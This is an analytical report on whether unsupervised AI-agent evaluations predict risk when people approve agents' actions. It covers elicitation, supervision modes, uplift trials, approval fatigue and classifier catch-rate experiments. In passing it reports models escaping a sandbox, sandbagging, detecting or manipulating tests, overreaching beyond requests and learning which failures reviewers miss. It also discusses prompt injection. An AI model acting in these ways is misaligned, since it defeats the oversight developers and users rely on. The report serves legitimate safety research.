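# Do fully autonomous evaluations predict risk for human-supervised deployments?

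## Tests without supervision and deployments with it

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. Many of these tests use an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. The agent usually works alone in the test, but in ordinary use a person can often approve, correct or stop what it does. How well the test results predict risk in supervised use depends on what that person does and what they want.

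A capture-the-flag challenge is one such test, a hacking exercise in which the agent must find a string of text, the flag, hidden on an unfamiliar machine. *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the British government's AI Security Institute helped to develop, includes a worked example. The agent starts in a sealed Linux environment with a command line, Python and a short instruction to explore the system and submit the flag. Without human involvement, it reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats. It has three attempts and a limit of 30 messages, and a line of code checks whether its answer contains the flag.

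Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, might use the same model, but it works quite differently when a developer runs it in Manual mode. If the developer asks it to repair a broken program, it can read the project's files, but according to Anthropic's documentation it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer reviews each proposed action and allows or refuses it.

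The hacking exercise is an autonomous evaluation, a test in which an agent works on a task from start to finish without anyone approving, correcting or helping. The coding session is a supervised deployment, the real use of an agent while a person approves its actions, reviews its plans or results, or watches and can interrupt. An approval step is a point where the agent must wait for a person to say yes or no.

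### What goes into an autonomous evaluation

Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in a feedback loop, over many turns, to solve complex problems. To set one up in Inspect, the evaluator supplies a dataset of tasks with correct answers, a solver (the model, its tools and the loop that keeps it running) and a scorer that grades the result. If the answer is a flag, the scorer only has to match text. If a good answer could take many forms, a second language model often grades it.

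The agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its commands away from the rest of the computer. The sandbox must still give the agent access to what the task requires. The UK AI Security Institute built its own sandboxing toolkit after finding that existing products might run Python code safely but cut the agent off from the internet or the file system. Sandboxes can also fail to contain the agent. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated as low severity.

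The number of attempts changes what a score means. Under a common measure, pass@k, an agent passes a task if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that solves a task one time in five therefore has an 89% chance of passing it in ten tries. The 89% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without penalty, while 20% is closer for a developer who runs a coding agent once.

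An evaluation can be automated without being autonomous. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls an evaluation automated when no person judges the individual answers. This definition concerns the grading, whereas autonomy depends on who does the work. The same line of code could score a capture-the-flag challenge whether an AI attempted it alone or people attempted it with an AI assistant.

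### Why evaluators leave people out

Testing without supervision saves money. With a hundred tasks, ten attempts per task and thirty commands per attempt, a reviewer would face 30,000 requests, and the evaluator would have to pay for the review again with every new model. Leaving out reviewers also makes results easier to repeat. Two reviewers will refuse different commands, and one reviewer may refuse different commands from day to day, so a gap between two models' scores might only reflect differences in reviewing. Automatic runs also finish sooner, since computers can work on many tasks at once and through the night. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

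Safety testers also want to see the most a model can do. They try to bring this out through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. They rewrite instructions that the model misread and let it reason for longer. If it refuses on safety grounds, they may switch off its safeguards or try to get around them. A determined attacker would do much the same, and a score that is low only because of a clumsy prompt would understate the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, advised testers on such "elicitation gaps" in its 2024 guidance. Tuning can also inflate a model's score, so the International Network advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of the tasks, typically 70% to 80%, and to report scores only on tasks they held back.

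Under the same guidance, a test should resemble, as far as is practical, the conditions in which people will use the model. That aim is in tension with the search for the model's maximum capability. Ten attempts by an unsupervised agent with its safeguards off may give a good estimate of what the model can do alone, but they do not resemble ordinary use of a coding assistant. They may also miss the maximum, because a person who corrects one mistake can get an agent past a point where it would otherwise have been stuck.

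### Forms of supervision

Approving each action is the closest form of supervision and the most tiresome, and Claude Code's Manual mode comes near to it. Anthropic notes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a developer cannot start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission. Developers may also develop approval fatigue, paying less attention over a long run of mostly harmless requests. The software developer Simon Willison doubts that having people click "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour at all.

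A person can instead approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal, and it normally doesn't change the source code until the developer accepts. The developer then chooses whether to approve the edits one at a time or let the agent make them without asking. If the agent doesn't have to ask, a single decision covers every later step, including steps that were not in the plan.

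Review of the finished work comes later still. In "accept edits" mode, the agent can change or even delete files in the project folder without asking, and the developer inspects the changes afterwards. This suits work that someone can undo, but it does little about a message that has already been sent.

In monitoring, the developer watches the agent work and can interrupt when something looks wrong, but doesn't have to make any decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defends this style, arguing that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. This argument assumes that the person is still watching and that the harmful step is slow enough to catch.

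Automated review uses a second model to decide which of an agent's actions can run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and make most edits inside the project folder unchecked, while a classifier judges whether most other actions are safe. Anthropic designed it to block actions that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person for approval. If it is running as a background script with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues working. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

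Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, so developers who want to approve each command have to choose that setting. Two other modes have no reviewer during the session. One refuses any action that would otherwise need an approval prompt, unless the developer has allowed it in advance. The other, "bypass permissions", runs nearly every action immediately, and Anthropic tells users to confine it to isolated environments such as containers. An agent in that mode inside a container works in much the same conditions as the agent hunting for the flag.

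These modes belong to one product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more general scale based on the user's role.

| Level | Role of the user | Who plans | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Drives the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Shares out tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time |
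| 3 | Consultant | Mainly the agent | Gives feedback and preferences, and can ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can run unattended on a simple job. So a benchmark score cannot be used to predict how closely people will supervise an agent later built on the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes looking at the software instead, by scoring the code that runs an agent for its possible impact and the oversight it provides, without running the agent.

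Feng and colleagues also sketch an "assisted evaluation", which adds a human user to the test. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a standby user grants approvals, then offers advice, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches the mark. This measures the least help the agent needs to succeed, which an autonomous evaluation can't show when the agent fails.

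### Ability, tendency and harm

A test may measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how much harm results. For example, an agent with access to a company's production database has the ability to wipe it if the agent can work out and run the right command. Its tendency to do so is how often it tries during ordinary work without being asked. The harm depends on many things outside the model, such as whether its login permits deletion, whether a person rejects the command and whether the company kept a backup.

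The capture-the-flag exercise measures only ability. The agent looks for the flag because it was told to, so a success doesn't show what it would do unprompted. The International Network therefore treats propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, separately.

Developers' safety policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold. At a "Critical" threshold, this duty begins during development. Google DeepMind (2025) uses a similar system of Critical Capability Levels. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could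 not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Crossing a threshold does not determine how much harm will follow, and OpenAI separately assesses how likely severe harm is when the model is deployed with its safeguards in place.

The thresholds also differ in whether they involve a person. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers automated research, and a model can meet it by fully substituting for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. An autonomous evaluation gives quite direct evidence of whether a model can replace researchers, but only indirect evidence of how much it can help someone make and use these weapons, since that person does part of the work. For sabotage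 by an AI system acting on its own, the policy considers evidence about the system's tendency to sabotage as well as its ability.

Feng and colleagues object to thresholds that depend on whether an agent completes a task unaided. If a user would simply click "yes", an agent that stops and waits for approval poses similar risks to one that can earn money entirely by itself, even though the fully autonomous agent looks more dangerous.

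### The person as safeguard and the person as operator

That objection works because it assumes a user who is happy to approve, which many users would not be. A person acts as a safeguard when they do not want the harm and may prevent it. Willison names two dangers for such a person to watch for: accidental damage, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the agent that reads it. Overreach is a third danger, in which the agent understands the request but goes further than its user asked, such as by merging its own changes into the main program before anyone has looked at them.

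Suppose a coding agent proposes a command to empty a folder, but the command refers to the folder by a variable that nobody has set. The shell would replace the variable with nothing, and the command would delete everything from the root of the file system down. A developer who reads the command and notices the mistake will refuse it. An autonomous evaluation has no such developer, so it would record the deletion. In a supervised deployment, the files would also be lost if the developer approved the command without reading it.

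A person acts as an operator when they direct the model towards a goal of their own, and in misuse that goal is the harm itself. (Feng and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a user who does the planning at level 1, but an operator in the wider sense can work at any level.) Anthropic's weapons threshold covers the case of someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon and asks a model for help. This person could supervise the model closely, approving every step in Manual mode, without making anyone else safer, because they have reason to refuse only the actions that would spoil the plan. Protection has to come from other safeguards, and Anthropic lists classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, access controls, and a continuing search for ways users get round them.

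The operator also brings abilities that the model lacks. They can handle laboratory equipment, notice that a result looks wrong, or supply a password that an unaided agent would have given up without. A model that fails an autonomous evaluation may therefore still be dangerous when a person is operating it. To find out how dangerous, researchers run uplift trials, in which they give AI to only some of the participants and compare how well the two groups do.

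## Three answers to whether the tests predict the risk

Researchers and developers can accept the same test results and still disagree about what they imply for a supervised agent. Some treat an unsupervised result as an upper limit on risk. They reason that a supervisor can only prevent harm, so a model that cannot do something dangerous alone cannot do it under supervision either. Others want to include people in the tests, because a person working with a model may do better or worse than the model alone. Still others expect supervisors to check less carefully over time until they approve almost everything an agent proposes, which would make the unsupervised result the realistic one.

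A developer who treats automated test results as an upper limit on risk can use them to clear a weak model for release. A developer who wants to test with people has to recruit participants and may wait months for results. Anyone who expects people to approve actions less carefully over time should assume that the approval step reduces risk only slightly.

### An upper limit on the harm

Suppose an agent causes a particular harm in one out of a hundred unsupervised runs, and is given a supervisor who can refuse its commands but never suggests any. A supervised run is then an unsupervised run with some actions removed, so the harm should happen in at most one run out of a hundred. It happens less often if the supervisor notices any of the dangerous commands, and a careless supervisor who approves everything leaves the rate at one in a hundred.

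The argument that a system is safe is simplest when the agent cannot cause the harm at all. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Developers use it in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer can show that its model lacks an ability the harm requires, it does not have to prove anything about the model's tendencies or how attentive its supervisors are, both of which are hard to measure.

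Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the plainest version of this argument. Google identifies the main foreseeable routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to complete such a route. It deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of these levels, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to such harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not critical. The reasoning is sound for the routes Google identified, but it does not cover routes that nobody foresaw.

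OpenAI used to rely on the same reasoning for severe risks in general. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it had been confident its models were safe to deploy because even the most advanced could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, even without safeguards. It expected this to change soon, and it has since been unable to rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The framework is still in force, and OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

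Anthropic gives a model's inability to cause harm a smaller and more temporary role. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, deliberately or inadvertently, carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For instance, a model used throughout an AI company might interfere with the training of its successors. When this risk first becomes plausible, a developer's case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the developer to add other evidence, such as code review, restrictions on what the models can access, and signs that they have no tendency to deceive.

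Irreversible sabotage matters most in this case, and Anthropic says this would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Whether a model is unable to carry it out therefore depends partly on the people reviewing its work. The same model might be able to hide a flaw from a tired reviewer but not from a careful one, so a developer cannot establish this inability by testing the model without reviewers.

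None of the three companies explicitly argues that a model that fails when working alone is safe under human supervision. Their weapons thresholds also count the help a model gives people, which is a different measure from how well it performs alone. Inferring supervised safety from unsupervised failure requires several premises, and the companies' own documents give reason to doubt some of them.

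#### The test has found the most the model can do

If evaluators get a model to succeed in 5% of attempts and a determined user gets it to succeed in 40%, the evaluators' result was not an upper limit on the model's ability. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them. It tries to compensate by giving the model extra computation and scaffolding (software that supplies tools and organises the work). It also sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. AI research is an exception because Google doubts that anyone will try much harder than it does to speed up this research with its models, so it can also judge this ability from its own progress.

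AI companies now commonly commit to elicitation, but their practice has sometimes lagged behind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven company policies that include it, among them those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had led to a serious underestimate.

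A model may score low because it is sandbagging, OpenAI's term for a model's ability and tendency to perform quite differently in an evaluation than under real conditions. OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Assuming a higher score keeps the argument valid, but the evaluator has to use judgement to decide how much higher it should be.

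#### The person adds no ability

A supervisor who only clicks "allow" or "refuse" adds very little, but few supervisors do only that. A developer who refuses a command will often explain what was wrong with it, and the explanation may give the agent what it lacked when it got stuck in the test. On the scale Feng and colleagues propose, even an approver, who does none of the planning, supplies passwords and clears obstacles.

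The premise fails when the operator wants to cause harm. An agent's failure in an unsupervised test is evidence only about what it can do alone, and this operator intends to work with it.

A related assumption, usually unstated, is that refusing an action never makes matters worse. An agent might switch off a firewall rule to install an update and then ask to switch it back on. If a supervisor finds the last command suspicious and refuses it, the machine stays exposed, though the agent would have restored the rule unsupervised. Such cases are probably uncommon, but they mean that supervising a run does not always make it safer.

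#### The agent behaves the same way in both settings

The comparison also assumes that the agent proposes the same actions whether or not someone can stop it. But an agent that is refused reads the refusal and tries something else, so the rest of the run may contain commands that no unsupervised test recorded. The agent might also recognise a test and act differently in it. Anthropic does not guarantee that it can always make a strong case against sabotage, partly because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

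#### How far the argument reaches

When these premises hold, the argument is strong, but only for harms that take skill. An agent's failure at capture-the-flag is good evidence about its ability to hack, but almost no evidence about whether it will cause accidents. A weak agent can still delete the wrong folder, and its weakness may make that more likely.

The argument also becomes less useful as models improve. A developer can clear a model that fails under strong elicitation, but if the model succeeds, the developer knows only that the supervised risk lies somewhere below a high upper limit. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate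 report on the risk of sabotage rather than rely only on those assessments.

### People as part of the test

The argument for including people in the tests is that the dangers the companies describe involve people using a model. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology at meaningful help to a novice, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a well-funded team that uses a model in place of a world-leading weapons specialist it would otherwise have to recruit.

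Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) develop this into a method in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They want evaluators to measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what search engines, public documents and ordinary software already allow. They argue that most current tests miss it. Benchmarks don't involve people, and studies that do tend to use them as judges. Google, for example, asked experts whether its Gemini models had answered 50 adversarial questions accurately. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful output, usually stop once the output appears, without checking whether a user could have done anything with it or found the same material through a web search.

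Their remedy is an experiment with at least three conditions. Some participants attempt the task with ordinary tools, the model attempts it alone, and other participants attempt it with the model. If H, AI and HAI stand for performance in those conditions, the uplift ratio is

U = HAI / H

and the synergy ratio, which compares the combination with whichever of the two does better separately, is

S = HAI / max(H, AI).

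Suppose 10% of people complete a hacking task with ordinary tools, the model alone completes it in 30% of attempts, and 45% of people with the model succeed. Then U is 4.5 and S is 1.5, so people with the model do better than either people or the model alone. If only 20% of people with the model succeed, U is still 2, but S falls to about 0.67. The model still helps these people, but they would do better to let it work alone. The result of an autonomous evaluation would be 30% in both cases.

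The uplift ratio, U, can be misleading, and the success rates behind it are at least as informative. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, although the larger rise adds a hundred times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small trial it could result from one lucky participant.

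Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for larger trials than safety researchers usually run. Missing a dangerous model would be worse than a false alarm, so they recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold one. To claim that a model is safe, researchers would have to show that any effect lies within limits they had set in advance, not just that they found no significant difference. Evaluators could sensibly apply this rule to autonomous tests as well, where a handful of failed attempts is weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

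Much of the support for such trials comes from people who study attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a trial with 157 participants, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. They recommend that evaluators routinely include studies of people working with AI when they assess hacking ability, and that regulators require developers to report uplift, because much less is known about who gains from AI than about what AI can do, particularly when the attackers are not experts. A hacking test gives a model a single score, but using the model could help a novice a lot and a professional only a little, or the reverse.

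Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, make a similar recommendation for different reasons. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests can be harder and more realistic, and can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness that only matter when AI works with people. They also hope to steer developers away from building replacements for people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue mainly from this concern in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, saying that a field that scores AI on superhuman performance without people will end up building AI to replace them. This may be a good reason to change the tests, but it concerns the direction of AI development and doesn't show that autonomous tests predict risk poorly. Centaur evaluations are also a new idea, and the Stanford Digital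 Economy Lab describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own as in preparation.

Some dangers can barely be tested without people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's new evaluations for harmful manipulation include studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Whether a model can change people's beliefs depends on how people respond to it, and a second model playing the listener is a doubtful substitute.

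#### What trials with people can miss

The obvious difficulty is time. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that a large trial can take months while new models arrive from week to week. They suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, with an equation of the form

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark and each β is a weight estimated from earlier models. Evaluators could then forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and save the human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This concedes quite a lot to the other side. If the forecasts turned out to be accurate, tests without people would predict the risk from people with AI after all, once enough trials had established the weights. The danger is a new model whose abilities differ in kind from those of the models behind the equation.

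The tasks are another problem, since no ethical trial can ask people to make a weapon. Participants work on harmless stand-ins instead. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation. A stand-in could meet that threshold and still leave nearly three quarters unexplained, and nobody can check whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on the real one.

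Tests with human participants can also make a model look safer than it is, because a volunteer with a few hours and no wish to hurt anyone may use it badly. Testing the model alone is a useful check, since an attacker who works badly with an agent can always give it the goal and let it run. Evaluators should therefore use the higher of the two results when estimating misuse risk. Testing with people is a useful supplement to the autonomous evaluation but a poor replacement for it.

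### Approval that fades with use

People who expect supervisors to review requests less carefully over time are mainly concerned with whether the supervisor is a reliable safeguard. They accept that an attentive person could stop a dangerous command, but doubt that the person will still be attentive after several hundred requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They begin with a developer who has two jobs when using a coding agent, getting the program fixed and supervising the agent. Each approval brings the first job closer to completion. The agent also produces plans, commands, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. To judge a single command properly, the developer has to remember what the agent has already done, what state the system is in and what the command is meant to lead to.

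People under that sort of load fall back on quick judgements. Mitchell and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, in which a proposal sways people who have not yet formed their own view. An approval request is well suited to producing anchoring because the reviewer sees a finished command and decides only whether to go ahead.

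The effects may get worse over months. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. A developer who has let an agent write every database query for a year is less able to notice a destructive one, and a beginner who has always used an agent may never have learned to spot one.

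They also describe a feedback loop that could affect the agent. Developers often use people's approvals to train or judge AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next reviewer even less careful. In the worst case, an agent could learn which failures reviewers tend to miss. Supervision would then help produce an agent that is harder to supervise, as well as failing to filter out harm.

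Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, raised a similar worry about policy before agents were common. Governments often permit a risky algorithm on condition that an official oversees its decisions. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the official's presence legitimises a system that might otherwise have been unacceptable. On this account, a weak safeguard can be worse than none if an organisation deploys a more dangerous agent because a person will be approving its actions.

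Mitchell and colleagues gather uneven evidence. Some of it concerns developers supervising coding agents, and some consists of developers' complaints that the work is dull. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That result is far from showing that someone will approve a command that wipes a disk. The mechanisms Mitchell and colleagues describe are plausible and long known, but how quickly and how much people become less careful about what they approve has to be measured.

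#### From weak approval to the autonomous result

Mitchell and colleagues are sceptical of testing before release because they think agents are too flexible for anyone to list everything they might do. They do not themselves conclude that autonomous tests give the realistic answer, and reaching that conclusion from fading approval takes two further steps.

One condition for the tests to give a realistic estimate of supervised risk is that reviewers approve almost every command without examining it. If reviewers still refuse half of the dangerous commands, and the harm takes only one command, the unsupervised figure is about double the supervised one, which makes it useful only as a rough estimate.

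The choice of autonomous test result also matters. When a developer stops reading approval requests, the agent is still repairing a program, with its safeguards on and no instruction to do harm. The test that resembles this situation gives an unsupervised agent ordinary work and counts how often it does something destructive or goes beyond the request. As developers review less, tests of an agent's tendencies become more realistic, but a hacking score still does not predict accidents.

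The argument adds little for misuse, because an operator who wants to cause harm won't refuse the harmful step, however alert they are.

### Whether better design can keep people attentive

European lawmakers have assumed that oversight can work if developers design for it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers are also supposed to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which a general coding assistant usually is not.

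A legal duty to oversee a system doesn't show that people can fulfil it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. For example, a stop button helps only if the overseer realises in time that they should press it.

Nobody can approve every action of an agent that takes hundreds, so the better reply is to ask for a person's judgement only where it matters most. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that the user has set. OpenAI similarly designed its browser agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences, require the user to watch while it worked on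 sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks. Organisations can then give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable.

A supervisor who is asked to approve only three of three hundred actions has time to read all three, and has less reason to approve them out of habit because each one is unusual. But the scheme depends on picking the right three. If a rule or classifier mistakes a destructive command for a harmless one, the command runs without anybody seeing it. Easy reversal limits the damage, except from leaked data, because an organisation that can undo a whole batch of actions doesn't need someone to catch each bad one in advance.

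Mitchell and colleagues are closer to this position than their title suggests, and they propose many remedies. Some slow the reviewer down at the right moment. Reviewers might write down what they expect before seeing the agent's proposal, which guards against anchoring, or might have to state the assumption behind an approval. Other remedies reduce the number of decisions by grouping related changes into one review. Organisations can also enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them do some of the underlying work without AI so that they keep the skill.

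Probably the most useful of their suggestions for settling the dispute is the "canary", a known error that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Canaries would measure attention in real work for as long as the organisation likes, and it could give reviewers a break or retraining if they missed several in a row. Review time is easier to track. If reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving the same share, they have probably stopped reading.

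Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of paying attention, and that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. One of their recommendations is that the reviewer should not benefit from approving. This is close to impossible for a developer working alone, who wants the program to run and is the only person there to check it.

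They also answer two more optimistic objections. The first is that people learned how far to trust search engines, so perhaps they will learn how far to trust agents. Their reply is that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. The second objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They accept that these help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong, and that a fluent one can persuade a tired reader to approve. Neither reply shows that designed oversight must fail, but the remedies haven't been proven to work on agents either. A defender of designed oversight has to show that the people in a particular arrangement catch dangerous actions and keep catching them.

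### Where the three answers part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can check, beginning with whether people stop dangerous actions. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses. A high catch rate that lasted for months would refute the claim that approval fades, at least for that form of supervision. A rate near zero would mean that the approval step deserves almost no credit for reducing risk. The upper limit on risk would hold in both cases, because it doesn't depend on an attentive supervisor. An hour-long experiment can't test whether approval fades, because the reviewers are still fresh.

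It also matters whether people with a model can do more than the model alone, which researchers can test by comparing the two. If people regularly get further, failing an autonomous evaluation isn't enough to clear a model that malicious users might obtain. If they rarely do, expensive trials with people will seldom change a decision, and a well-elicited score for the model alone will be a fair guide to misuse. The answer could easily vary by field, because a hacking agent can carry out an attack itself, whereas a model that advises on laboratory work needs a person to do the physical steps.

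Some people treat the unsupervised result as an upper limit on risk, while others expect human approval to become less careful over time. Both groups apply results from unsupervised runs to supervised ones, so both assume that the agent acts the same when a person can step in. If the agent behaves better in tests than at work, the upper limit is too low. If it becomes more cautious when someone can refuse its actions, the unsupervised result overstates the risk, even if that person approves every request without reading it.

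## Experiments on whether people reject dangerous agent actions

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people supervising AI agents reject dangerous actions. Professional testers refused about 14% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent seemed to propose. People without software backgrounds refused about 60% of the actions that a personal assistant agent proposed beyond what its user had asked for. If a harm takes only one action, a 14% refusal rate leaves the risk close to the unsupervised result, and a 60% rate cuts it by more than half.

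### One dangerous command in a coding session

The coding experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the announcement that most new sessions would stop asking for approval of each action. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

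The testers refused in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance would rarely shift that rate by more than about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

This drop is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but each tester saw one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random.

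Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its catch rate did not fall in longer sessions. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
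| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943. The testers would have added less than one percentage point to the classifier's catch rate. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of the commands it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% through.

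How much an unsupervised test overstates harm depends heavily on the type of reviewer in the deployment. If an agent in such a test proposed commands like these, the count of dangerous commands would overstate the harm by about a sixth for a deployment with these testers approving commands, and about ninefold for one with the classifier. Evaluators can easily account for the classifier by switching it on during the test, since it doesn't need a person.

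#### How far the result reaches

None of the testers was working on their own project, so they would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted a folder. Some may have approved actions just to keep the session moving. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so the catch rate on real projects could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

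Because each person got only one planted command, the experiment also can't show how catch rates vary between people. Perhaps a few testers would have caught nearly every dangerous command, or perhaps everyone catches one occasionally. The difference would matter to a company that could choose its reviewers.

Anthropic was also arguing for fewer prompts, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Its interest in reducing prompts doesn't change the count of 143, which an outside vendor recorded, but may have influenced the choice of comparison. Anthropic built the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it should do best on clearly dangerous commands. The experiment compared the classifier with people answering the existing permission prompts, and didn't test prompts that explained the danger better.

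The announcement also gives no figure for harmless commands that the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have had a perfect catch rate. Anthropic still recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Unrequested actions by a personal assistant

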